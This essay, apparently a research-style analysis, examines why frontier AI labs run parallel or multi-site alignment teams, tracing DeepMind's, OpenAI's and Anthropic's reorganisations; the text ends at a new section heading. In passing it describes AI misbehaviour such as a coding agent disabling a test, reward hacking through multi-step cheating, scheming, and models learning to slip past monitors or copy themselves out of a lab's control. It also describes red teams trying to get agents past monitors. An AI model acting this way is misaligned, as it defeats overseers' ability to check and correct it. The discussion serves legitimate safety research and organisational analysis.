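# Why an AI lab might run two alignment teams, and whether the duplication is worth it

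## What it means for a lab to run two alignment teams

On 21 February 2024 Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, announced a new organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. Its leader, Anca Dragan, split her time between DeepMind and her computer science lab at the University of California, Berkeley. The organisation combined existing safety teams with new groups. One of the new groups, in the United States, was to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. It was to work alongside Scalable Alignment, DeepMind's existing London team, which was studying how to control AI systems more capable than people.

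Google disclosed little else. The organisation's other teams would build safeguards into Gemini, with early attention to bad medical advice, child safety and the amplification of bias. Dragan said that DeepMind would put more resources into safety and would "soon" commit to a framework for evaluating the risks of its models. Google would not say how many people it meant to hire, and it gave no reason for having one AGI safety group in London and another in America. Dragan came closest to giving one when she said that work on present-day harms and work on catastrophic risks often lead to the same technical fixes. That is a reason to put Gemini's safety and AGI safety in one organisation, but it doesn't explain why AGI safety needed two teams. Most explanations since then have come from outsiders. The first was a reporter's guess that Google wanted the new team near its headquarters while it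 competed with its rivals and tried to look responsible.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI had set up a group with a similar mission in July 2023. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, which is hardest when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Developers commonly train a model to predict text and then adjust it according to people's judgements of its answers, which works as long as people can judge them. If people miss a subtle error, the training rewards it. A model may also reach a good answer by reasoning that nobody sees, or behave well in every situation its developers tried but badly in one they didn't. In 2024 Dragan called this last problem open, saying she knew of no way to be confident that a model would not misbehave on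 rare occasions that testing is unlikely to cover.

Parallel teams are two or more groups in one company working at the same time on the same or closely related safety problems. A site is a city or campus where a team works in person. Having parallel teams is different from having several sites, because a lab can have two teams at one site or one team at two sites. Google DeepMind has had both arrangements.

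### How Google came to have two sites

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the London company became part of Google in 2014. Google also had its own AI research group, Google Brain, in Mountain View, California. The Next Web reported that the two groups had become internal rivals by the time Google merged them. On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, combined them into one unit under Hassabis and named it Google DeepMind.

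Pichai and Hassabis explained that decision in *Google DeepMind*, saying that putting the talent in "one focused team" with Google's computing power would speed up progress and help Google build more capable systems more safely. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that many people in 2010 had thought general AI was decades away, but that AI was now advancing exponentially. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, interpreted the decision as an attempt by Google not to fall behind in the AI race.

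Google merged two research groups to move faster, and ten months later it announced a second group for AGI safety. These decisions are somewhat at odds. If one focused team can build a powerful model faster, anyone who wants two teams to make the model safe needs to explain how safety work differs. Explanations exist, but they depend heavily on what the two teams are supposed to do.

### Four arrangements that get called duplication

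Two teams with nearly the same mission statement can be related in at least four ways. A quick test for which one applies is to ask what the company would lose if it closed one of the teams.

| Arrangement | An example from alignment | What closing one team would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different parts of one job | One team trains a model to have the aims its designers want, and the other builds monitors to catch the model if that training fails. | Part of the job goes undone |
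| Rival approaches to one problem | To supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors, one team has AI systems debate before a human judge, and the other changes the training so that long-range cheating earns nothing. | One of the bets on a solution |
| Repetition of the same work | Two teams each test whether the same tool for reading a model's internal activity can detect harmful requests. | Some confidence in the result, or nothing |
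| One team checking another | One team builds a monitor for AI agents, and the other tries to get an agent past it. | The chance to find the monitor's faults early |

Teams that do different parts of one job have a division of labour. Strictly, this isn't duplication, though it can look like it from outside. It typically fails when each team assumes that an awkward part of the problem belongs to the other, which leaves a gap. Avoiding gaps takes meetings, shared documents and somebody with the authority to settle disputes. The time and quality a company loses this way are its coordination cost.

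Rival approaches make sense when nobody knows which will work. One approach DeepMind has researched is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a person judges, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. One weakness is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, so its opponent cannot tell which one hides the flaw. DeepMind researchers have published a version of debate that makes progress on this problem. In it, the opponent attaches probabilities to the claims, and the dishonest debater has to show which probability is unreasonable.

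The other approach, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), does not strengthen the judge. It rewards an AI agent for each step based on the overseer's forecast of where that step leads, not on the eventual outcome. The agent then has no incentive to learn a multi-step scheme for cheating its way to a high score, even one the overseer could never have detected. It still has a reason to carry out long plans whose benefits the overseer can foresee, but it presumably misses good plans that the overseer cannot follow. Having both approaches is worthwhile because debate fails in a different way, when a clever argument fools the judge.

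Critics of duplication usually have repetition in mind, and whether repetition is wasteful depends on whether anyone planned it. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret, are an example. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried them on a variety of practical tasks, found mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere. A second team that deliberately repeated those tests with its own code could have confirmed this major change of direction or exposed a mistake behind it. If the team had instead repeated them because it had never heard of the first team's work, it would have spent just as much effort, and perhaps nobody would ever have compared the results.

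A checking team looks for faults in another team's solution and doesn't need one of its own. Experiments in AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad, already commonly work this way. Researchers split into a blue team that builds defences and a red team that attacks them. Who manages whom matters more in this arrangement than in the others, because a checker who answers to the people being checked has a reason to go easy on them.

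Two teams make independent attempts when they try to solve or check the same thing without relying on each other's work. Rival approaches, planned repetition and checking can all take this form. The value of independence depends on how well the teams avoid correlated errors, which are mistakes that separate teams tend to make together because they share data, methods, training or managers. If both teams learned the same methods from the same supervisor, the lab may pay twice as much for work with the same blind spots.

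None of the four arrangements requires two teams. Debate and MONA come from the same DeepMind team, which also attacks its own defences. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe the team's work as one overall approach made up of many bets, and list stress testing among its newer areas. A second team adds separation, because it has its own manager, its own recruits and possibly its own site. That separation is mostly a nuisance when the teams are dividing labour, but it is nearly the whole reason to use a second team for checking.

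### What became of the two teams

The London team had lost its leader before Google made its announcement. Geoffrey Irving, best known for his work on debate, had led Scalable Alignment and co-written its 2022 recruitment post. On 5 February 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) said he was joining as a research director. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, described Scalable Alignment as DeepMind's "AGI-focused safety team". Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024.

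Google's news came sixteen days after the institute's. The dates are the only evidence that the American team was a replacement for what London had lost, but a company of Google's size probably spent more than two weeks planning a new organisation.

By August 2024, Scalable Alignment had merged with its London sister team, called simply Alignment, to form the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT. Alignment had generated the ideas that Scalable Alignment was meant to scale up. Dragan led ASAT with Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted as a member, after growing by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. One half worked on alignment proper. The other half, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and ran the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, which looks like the framework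 Dragan had promised in February. ASAT was part of her larger organisation, which also included a team for the safety of current Gemini models and another working on how to align models with people whose values differ.

DeepMind's descriptions of its structure from August 2024 on include no separate US group for AGI safety, so the new American team's recruits most likely joined ASAT. In 2022, anyone who took an alignment job at DeepMind had to live in London. By early 2025, ASAT was offering most of its jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, with New York as a possibility. That the American team merged into ASAT is an inference from those job offers and from the team's accounts of itself, and the "new team" of February 2024 may never have been much more than a plan to hire in California.

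In 2026, ASAT is clearly a single team under Shah. Farquhar and Shah tell applicants that most people will be most productive in San Francisco or London. American and British applicants use different forms, but the team and research plan are the same. If DeepMind ever had two AGI safety teams working independently on two continents, it had them for about six months, which is too short a time to find out whether two such teams do better than one. Google's case is better evidence of how one alignment team works across two sites.

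Google still has parallel work, but it is now between ASAT and the rest of the company. ASAT used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day safety problems because it thought they took a lot of effort and were poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. So ASAT has a new area, Deep Alignment, whose members work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into the released models. As the two groups focus more on the same models, their work can overlap more.

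Frontier Safety has changed in the same way. In 2024 ASAT did much of that work itself, and two years later many teams across Google share it. The safety assessment of Gemini 3 Pro shows a fairly clean division of labour. ASAT contributed the tests of whether the model could act stealthily and whether it understood its own situation, while partner teams contributed the research on manipulation and cyberattacks.

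Google has also moved another group of safety staff around the company. When it merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023, it left its work on responsible AI in Google Research. A year later it moved the Responsible AI team into DeepMind so that its researchers could work directly with the people building Gemini, according to UKTN's *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team* (2024). In August 2026, a few weeks after Hassabis handed the running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026), Google decided to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team would join the global affairs organisation, closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. It is unclear how far this team overlaps with the one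 that arrived in 2024, and ASAT was not part of the move. Some people inside Google feared that the responsibility team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a worry about access, without which a team can hardly check models.

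## The case that the teams do different jobs

Google never explained why it wanted the American team it announced in 2024, but DeepMind had already explained an earlier pair of AGI safety teams. In a May 2022 recruitment post for DeepMind, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving described how its two London teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, differed. The post is probably the most explicit defence of parallel alignment teams that a frontier lab has published. Shah and Irving wrote that Alignment generated approaches and Scalable Alignment made them work on the strongest models. They said this was only "very roughly" true, and their project lists show that the division was not strict.

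### Generating ideas and scaling them

The two teams set out to prevent different failures. Alignment studied how to avoid AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes, such as a coding agent that switches off a test when it knows it mustn't. Scalable Alignment studied how to make very capable systems do what people want when people can't easily tell what that is. For example, a medical answer might contain an error too subtle for the doctors rating it to notice, even if the model had no hidden aim.

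The teams also chose their projects differently. Alignment ran many small projects at once. To start one, a researcher had to explain how it would reduce existential risk, persuade a manager that it would do so about as well as anything else the researcher could do, and then persuade enough colleagues to join. Shah and Irving described the team's members as people with very different agendas who wouldn't normally work together.

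Scalable Alignment ran fewer, more focused projects. Shah and Irving didn't say that its plan required this, but it probably did, because the parts of the plan depended on one another:

- People would get help in supervising a model, for example from AI systems that criticise its answers.
- The model's explanations would have to match its actual reasoning.
- Researchers would attack the model to bring out failures that don't appear in normal use.

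Without honest explanations, a model could decide what to do and invent a justification afterwards. Even an honest record of its reasoning might run to terabytes, so supervisors would need help reviewing it. Rare failures would still go unnoticed unless attackers searched for them, and the attackers needed the other two parts of the plan to know what counts as a failure. Because the parts depend on each other in this way, it would be hard to divide such a plan among people with unrelated agendas.

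Alignment used conceptual arguments to check whether a technique could plausibly scale, which Shah and Irving said let it "iterate much faster at the cost of getting less useful feedback from reality". Suppose somebody proposes rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning as well as for its final answer. Researchers might work out in an afternoon that the scheme fails once the reasoning is too long for anyone to read. But to learn that tired human raters reward whichever step sounds most confident, they would have to train a model and show its reasoning to real people, which is slow and expensive. A lab that only argues will accumulate ideas that fail on real models. If it only runs large experiments, it can test few ideas and may choose bad ones.

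The two kinds of work also needed different people. Scalable Alignment advertised for cognitive scientists to run experiments on human judgement, with no machine learning experience required, and for software engineers who could write high-performance code. Alignment advertised for neither, and many of the projects open to its engineers used smaller models. This is good evidence that the division was real, since a lab would have little reason to recruit cognitive scientists for one team if both did the same work.

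### Where the London boundary held

The project lists in the same post are a better test than the slogan. The table sorts some of the listed work by subject, including both current projects and earlier work that team members had led or contributed to.

| Subject | Alignment | Scalable Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of agents | Diagrams of an agent's incentives; the meaning of "agency" in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation | None listed |
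| Building large language models | None listed | Training and analysis of Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
| Human supervision | Learning from feedback on hypothetical behaviour; testing feedback on a model's process | Debate; answers that come with verified quotes |
| Interpretability | Tools for understanding how large language models work | Methods for matching a model's explanations to its reasoning |
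| Exposing failures | Demonstrations of models that learn the wrong aim | Using one language model to attack another |

The teams' work was separate in the top rows of the table. Nobody listed under Scalable Alignment was working on the philosophy of agency, and nobody listed under Alignment was training Gopher. Further down, their interests overlapped. Both teams wanted to understand how large language models work internally and were interested in eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

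The two teams' work on failures overlapped more in purpose than in method. Researchers can use one language model to attack another and so find faults in an existing model. They can also demonstrate a model learning the wrong aim, which shows that a feared kind of failure is possible. A lab could reasonably want both kinds of work and also question why the people doing it had different managers.

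The lists give the least support to the idea of a handover. If one team generated approaches and the other scaled them, some of Scalable Alignment's projects should have started in Alignment, but there is little sign that any did. Scalable Alignment's leading example of how to help human supervisors was debate, which its leader, Irving, had been publishing on since 2018. Latent knowledge is the closest to a shared idea that might have passed from one team to the other. Such transfers can take years, and DeepMind merged the teams about two years after the post, so the arrangement may not have had time to work. But in 2022 the teams looked more like two research groups with different styles than two stages of one process.

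Division of labour can explain why DeepMind had two teams, but since both were in London, it can't explain why Google would want one of them in California. If anything, it counts against the move, because a team that scales another team's ideas benefits from working near it. Applying the 2022 explanation to the American team would also be an outsider's inference.

### OpenAI's division by time horizon

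OpenAI divided its safety work by how advanced the AI was. OpenAI (2023) described three teams in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Safety Systems did research and built tools to deploy OpenAI's best models safely. Superalignment worked on aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people. Preparedness, which was new, would track and prepare for severe risks from increasingly capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a chart that December, which The Decoder reproduced, OpenAI assigned current models to Safety Systems, frontier models to Preparedness and superintelligence to Superalignment.

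OpenAI said it treated superintelligence separately because its existing methods would stop working once people could no longer supervise the systems reliably. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of nearly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem in four years, but it closed the team in 2024. Another, more practical reason for a separate team, which OpenAI didn't give, is that a group responsible for both the next product release and a problem four years away will tend to spend its time on the release.

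Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the distinction in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He saw three tasks that come in order and need different solutions. He thought the best solution to an earlier task probably wouldn't work on a later one, though a solution to a later task would sometimes solve an earlier one too. If he is right, a team that only refines today's methods could keep improving them and still have nothing that works on the later tasks.

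Inside OpenAI, however, the head of Preparedness divided the same teams differently, by who does the harm. In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) said that Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems and Superalignment worried about bad AIs. That left Preparedness with "bad people doing bad things with AI", which is very close to his description of Safety Systems. The two teams may have differed in scale and foresight, because he added that Preparedness would forecast how catastrophic risks develop as well as measure them.

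Madry's version doesn't quite fit his own team's remit either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also required Preparedness to track "model autonomy". The highest level of that risk included a model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's control or carry out AI research entirely by itself. Superalignment was set up to address these dangers from bad AIs.

The framework more clearly separated measuring a danger from fixing it. Preparedness ran the tests and wrote regular reports for a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company. It had to call on other teams for the fixes, including Safety Systems, Superalignment and the security staff. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it requires coordination, because the quality of a report that recommends fixes depends on the answers Preparedness gets from the other teams.

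### OpenAI's teams in 2026

OpenAI's job pages from 2026 describe a more complicated arrangement, in which its Alignment group has at least two subteams, both hiring in San Francisco. The listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to understand what users are asking for, act on it within safety limits, check what they did and report their limitations honestly. In one project, on "confessions", the team trains models to admit, after answering, where the answer fell short, for example because they made something up or cheated on the task.

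The other subteam, Alignment Oversight, studies how to supervise and correct AI agents (OpenAI, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, 11 May 2026). Broadly, it watches the model that Alignment Science changes. It builds systems that people already use, including code review and a monitor for the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

There is a good technical reason to keep those jobs somewhat separate. If researchers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to behave badly in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor will stop flagging it in either case. OpenAI wants Alignment Oversight to feed what it learns back into training while keeping the oversight systems effective and independent. It doesn't say what would threaten their independence, but this risk is presumably a large part of the threat.

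In practice, the subteams' duties overlap. Alignment Science's recruits will also build monitors, Alignment Oversight's will also work on training, and both will test for scheming and covert actions. The old division by time horizon has almost disappeared inside the group. Alignment Science publishes research and also puts promising techniques into released models. Alignment Oversight does long-term research alongside short deployment sprints, and its projects typically last three to six months.

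In 2023 Safety Systems was the team for current models, but OpenAI now describes some of its work in much the same language Superalignment could have used. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a Safety Systems team that looks for the risks of misaligned AGI "far in advance" of any harm. Its researchers build worst-case demonstrations, turn them into repeatable tests and study why safeguards break. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* describes a second Safety Systems team, which wants methods that start from current models but still work for "AGI and beyond".

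The two most similar teams both have "oversight" in their names. Safety Oversight belongs to Safety Systems and develops AI monitors to catch misuse and misalignment, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*. Alignment Oversight also develops monitors, and each team tests its systems by attacking them. Safety Oversight has the additional job of catching people who misuse a model, but an outsider would struggle to say which team should build a monitor for a misaligned agent.

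One OpenAI job listing, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, does suggest the kind of handover that was hard to find at DeepMind. The job is on another Safety Systems team, whose work may include "future versions" of auto-review, an oversight tool that OpenAI presents on its alignment research site. So it seems alignment researchers built an early version and a team closer to the products is developing it further, which is roughly what Shah and Irving had in mind.

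Job pages are weak evidence that the teams duplicate each other's work. Managers write them broadly to attract applicants, and two teams that both list scheming may be running quite different experiments. The pages are better evidence of the teams' responsibilities, which clearly overlap.

The teams also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* says the company needs people to carry out important alignment and safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner". OpenAI attributes this to quickly changing priorities, but important work was still falling between several teams with neighbouring remits.

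Preparedness has moved towards dividing its work by subject. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI denies this, but says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to its head of safety. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, a Preparedness role, is open in London as well as San Francisco, unlike the other OpenAI research jobs described here. The division of work does not explain why that subject should have a second site.

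### Why a boundary in time moves

The main objection to dividing safety work by time horizon is that a frontier model becomes a current model when the company releases it. Under OpenAI's 2023 scheme, Preparedness would study a model's dangers before release and Safety Systems would handle its safety afterward. The teams could hand over a model every few months, along with everything they had learned about it, or they could keep working on the problems they knew best and end up studying the same models. OpenAI's job pages suggest that its teams have mostly done the second.

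Problems also move from future systems to current ones. In 2023, the worry that a model might scheme against its developers was mainly about future systems. By 2026, OpenAI was recruiting people to test frontier models for scheming and to build the remedies into its products. DeepMind's AGI safety researchers have likewise moved closer to Gemini.

Dragan said in 2024 that present-day and catastrophic risks often share technical fixes, which supports the same objection. She also said that work on either improves the other, and she thought this attitude was part of why DeepMind's leaders had wanted to hire her. The measures she favoured fit the claim fairly well. They included better estimates of a model's uncertainty, monitoring while the model runs, and asking the user to confirm consequential decisions. A confirmation request can stop today's assistant from deleting the wrong files and could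 stop a much more capable agent from causing more serious harm.

Google DeepMind later made a similar argument for a new subteam, Applied Interpretability. Its job is to use information from inside models to make Google's released products safer, and the AGI safety team argued that this would also reduce existential risk, directly and indirectly. If so, a team for current models and a team for AGI will often want to build the same thing.

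Dragan's view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 claim that existing alignment methods would fail on superintelligence, though each could be right about a different stage. A confirmation request works as long as the user understands what the agent is asking. Once the user can't judge the answer, the request gives false comfort, and the lab needs something like debate to help. The value of a separate long-term team therefore depends on how suddenly that point arrives. If it arrives gradually, the people working on each generation of models can adapt their methods as they go, but if it arrives suddenly, somebody needs to have worked on the later problem beforehand. Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI, by learning from each release, might fail to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous, discontinuous cases.

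A lab can avoid the moving boundary by dividing the work by function. Anthropic separates alignment research on training from research on evaluation and oversight, and has other groups for interpretability and for stress-testing what its models can do. Every generation of models needs all of this work, so the boundaries don't shift as the models improve. But none of these groups has the distant future as its main job, so long-term work competes within each group with work on current models.

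## The case for putting safety researchers at more than one site

OpenAI said it was expanding in London to hire researchers who won't move, and Google said it reorganised its Responsible AI teams to put safety staff close to the people who build the models. Either reason could explain a second city, which a division of labour doesn't. But neither company was explaining a second alignment team, so applying these reasons to the American team Google announced in February 2024 is an outsider's inference.

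### People who won't move

In the comments under DeepMind's 2022 recruitment post, a reader asked whether people who didn't live in London could work remotely. Shah said they couldn't, but that DeepMind would help with visas. He had been through the process and thought it had taken five to ten hours. A commenter guessed, without offering data, that 90% of the interested people outside London still wouldn't move there, even with a free visa.

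Shah agreed that DeepMind was losing "a lot of potential talent", but said it gained productivity from people working together in person. The rule covered all of DeepMind, and he wasn't convinced enough that remote work mattered to push for an exception.

They were arguing about remote work, and a second office involves a different tradeoff. If the guess was right, DeepMind could hire from only about ten of every 100 interested people outside London. Remote work would let it hire from all 100, but they would no longer share an office with anyone. Suppose another 30 would work in San Francisco, because they live nearby or would rather move there. With an office there, DeepMind could hire from 40 of the 100, and all of them would still work in person with colleagues. DeepMind would keep the benefit Shah described within each office but lose some of it between the two.

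Whether 30 more candidates are worth that loss depends on who they are. A lab with many good applicants for each job can do without most of the pool, unless the people it misses are much better than those it hires. That is most likely with senior researchers, who are scarce and often have students, a laboratory or a family keeping them in place. Dragan, who kept her lab at Berkeley while leading DeepMind's safety organisation, may be an example, though neither she nor Google has given this as a reason for the American team.

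### OpenAI's London hub

OpenAI (2023) chose London for its first office abroad, saying it wanted to "bring in diverse perspectives" and speed up its work. On 26 February 2026, when it had about 30 researchers there, it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, it cited Britain's "world-class talent" in machine learning and the sciences, its universities and its culture of collaboration across disciplines. OpenAI didn't say how many people it would hire or how much it would spend (Business Recorder, *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US*, 2026).

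Those reasons support recruiting in London but don't address the value of a separate team. One possible source of recruits is Google DeepMind, which has around 2,000 employees in Britain. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that OpenAI had hired from DeepMind and said its pay would be "very competitive" with DeepMind's. He also thought researchers would like OpenAI's "bottom-up" culture, in which they can pursue their own ideas.

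This makes sense for OpenAI, but it weakens the talent argument as a reason to think a second site benefits safety in general. When an alignment researcher moves from DeepMind to OpenAI within London, the number of people working on alignment stays the same. A second site adds to the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise not have worked on alignment.

London is also an expensive place to hire researchers. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year, or about £2.3 million each. Most of the cost was salaries and share awards. The average covers all kinds of staff, so it is a poor guide to what an alignment researcher earns, but it suggests that OpenAI is unlikely to have a London office to save money.

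OpenAI also promised that researchers in London would "own key components" of its frontier model development, strengthening its work on data, evaluation, alignment and reliability. This could mean that London will run some of OpenAI's alignment research, or other work that benefits alignment. Either way, OpenAI was describing a division of labour and did not mention a second group working independently on the same problems.

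OpenAI's job pages also seem to describe one team in two cities rather than two rival teams. *Researcher, Alignment* is a San Francisco listing, but the hire may do the same job in London instead, "subject to team needs and location approval". Other alignment jobs are less flexible. OpenAI expects researchers in Alignment Oversight to spend three days a week in the San Francisco office. For Alignment Science, it prefers San Francisco but will consider exceptional remote candidates who can work independently, which is roughly the exception that Shah declined to push for at DeepMind.

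OpenAI has kept expanding in London since February. In April 2026 it secured its first permanent office there, with room for 544 people, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It had around 200 employees in the city at the time, including sales, policy and customer support staff. The office is for all of these teams, so its capacity doesn't show how much alignment research will happen in London. OpenAI had paused its main British data centre project a week before securing the office, so it evidently thought the researchers were worth having in Britain whether or not the computers were there too.

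### Anthropic's London researchers

Anthropic appears to have more safety researchers in London than OpenAI had researchers in total there in February. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe and nearby markets, wrote in April 2026 that the company had more than 200 employees in London, including around 60 AI safety researchers. TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion* reported her figures and the company's plan for an office with space for about 800 people.

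Anthropic's recruitment suggests that many of the sixty people work for teams led from San Francisco, although sixty could make up a large second team. In an undated advertisement for an Alignment Science job in London, Anthropic told applicants that the team's hub was in San Francisco and that they would have to travel there occasionally. It was prioritizing the San Francisco teams, so London applicants might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit.

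According to the advertisement, Anthropic was hiring "opportunistically" in London for two research areas, AI control and alignment stress-testing. In stress-testing, researchers deliberately create misaligned models to learn how misalignment might arise. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the advertisement may be older than much of the London office's growth, and White's 60 may include people in other safety teams.

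Anthropic's more recent recruitment shows the same preference for San Francisco. In autumn 2026, it opened a paid residency to professors, technical founders and senior engineers who wanted to move into AI safety, with separate application forms for America and Britain. It preferred residents to work in San Francisco but allowed remote work, especially for shorter placements, and warned that most of its full-time research jobs require moving to the city. Anthropic is therefore accepting much the same loss that Shah accepted in 2022, but with a different hub. The exception for residents is sensible because people who already run a laboratory or a company are among the least likely to move for a six-week job.

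Anthropic had other motives for growing in London. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that British officials had courted the company after its dispute with the American government over military uses of its models. Anthropic also works with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests its models. Being near the institute could help Anthropic's safety researchers, though that benefit comes from working with outside testers and doesn't require a second alignment team.

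So many labs are now expanding in London that each may gain less from being there. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. "It's all about talent," an executive at the developer British Land told CNBC. British Land has an interest in giving that explanation because it lets offices, but the explanation agrees with what OpenAI said. Constantin also reported that the newcomers were bidding up pay for the people London's own startups wanted to hire. If the supply of researchers doesn't grow as fast as the office space, the labs will increasingly hire from one another.

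### Close to the people who build the models

Google gave the other reason in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He was also moving the remaining model-building teams out of Google Research, so the Responsible AI teams would otherwise have stayed in a division that no longer built the models they were meant to improve.

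Working close to the people who build a model would help safety researchers fix problems in time. Suppose researchers find that a model tells users what they want to hear. To fix this, they may need to find out which data the next version will use, persuade its builders to change the data or the rewards, and check that the change hasn't made the model worse at something else. They have to do all this before the builders finish the model. Researchers who hear about the training run late can still report the problem, but the easiest time to fix it may have passed.

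Pichai sent only some of Google's responsibility teams to DeepMind. He had recently moved others into the company's central Trust and Safety group, where Google was investing more in testing. He said the changes would clarify who was accountable and strengthen the "feedback loop" between models, products and users. Google was under some pressure to show these improvements. It had paused a Gemini feature that produced inaccurate historical images, as Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* noted. Pichai didn't connect the transfer to that episode in his note to employees.

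Google later used almost the same argument to move the Gemini app team into DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* promised better feedback, faster releases and more efficient post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. So the closeness argument isn't specific to safety. Google seems to believe that most people who work on Gemini should be in the same organisation as its builders, although in 2026 it moved a responsibility team away from them and into global affairs.

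Pichai's note was about closeness on the organisation chart and didn't mention which cities the teams worked in. A team that joins DeepMind without changing desks gets the same bosses and priorities as the builders, and probably easier access to their code, but it doesn't see them in person every day. The April 2024 transfer is therefore good evidence that Google values closeness, but only indirect evidence that it would open a safety team in another city to get it.

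### When the two reasons conflict

The researchers a lab most wants to hire may not live in the city where it trains its models. If a talented researcher in London won't move and the main training team is in San Francisco, the lab has to either hire her in London, away from that team, or lose her. Anthropic usually requires researchers to work in San Francisco but makes exceptions.

Another solution is to move some of the model building to the second city. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* job is in London, with no remote work, and involves designing and scaling up architectures for the company's flagship models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* job is also in London and involves helping to train the Claude models that customers use. A safety researcher in London can therefore sit near some of the people who build the models. But those people may not decide what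 goes into the next training run, which is often the decision the safety researcher needs to influence.

A lab can also give the second site work that depends less on the people developing its models. Control experiments require access to a finished model, but perhaps not daily conversations with its developers. Changing how a production model learns is much harder to do from a distance. This might be why Anthropic chose control and stress-testing for London, although it didn't give this reason.

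Google had two reasons to put safety researchers in California as well as London. After the 2023 merger it had AI researchers in both places, so a safety team in only one would have been far from many of its colleagues. California also had plenty of potential recruits who wouldn't move to Britain. These reasons are probably the best explanation for the American team, and they would have justified it even if its research plan had been identical to London's. But they don't require the two groups to have separate managers or research plans, and a single team with members in both places would have served just as well.

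### Giving a site a whole component

OpenAI promised that its London site would own components, which is a common way to deal with distance between sites. A site owns a component if its staff decide how to build it, do the work and answer for the result. This arrangement avoids duplication when the other site can use the component without knowing much about how it works.

A London team could work on tests for deception fairly independently. The San Francisco team could send it each new model, and it could return the scores and examples of the model's worst behaviour. The two teams would have to agree on what the tests are for and when the results are due, but the San Francisco team wouldn't need to attend London's design meetings. A method for training models to be honest would be harder to separate, because each change to it can interact with whatever else the builders changed that week.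 The teams would have to talk constantly or risk undoing each other's work.

Even a suitable component needs an owner with enough authority and resources. If the London team needs San Francisco's approval for every new test, or has to wait for computing time and access to unreleased models, its results will arrive late. A San Francisco team with a release in two weeks will then write its own tests. OpenAI would end up with two unplanned sets of tests, and might struggle to persuade either site to give up its own.

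OpenAI hasn't divided its alignment work this cleanly. Its San Francisco teams are still recruiting for so much of it that the London office can own at most part of the work. The job open in either city is also slightly at odds with the idea of a site owning its work. If a researcher can do the same work in London or San Francisco, the work belongs to the team, and her location is mainly a matter of convenience.

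When one team has full ownership of an area, no other team is responsible for catching its mistakes, which matters more for safety than for most engineering. Users usually complain about a faulty coding tool, but a faulty deception test can give a deceptive model a good score and falsely reassure people.

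## The case for two teams attacking the same problem

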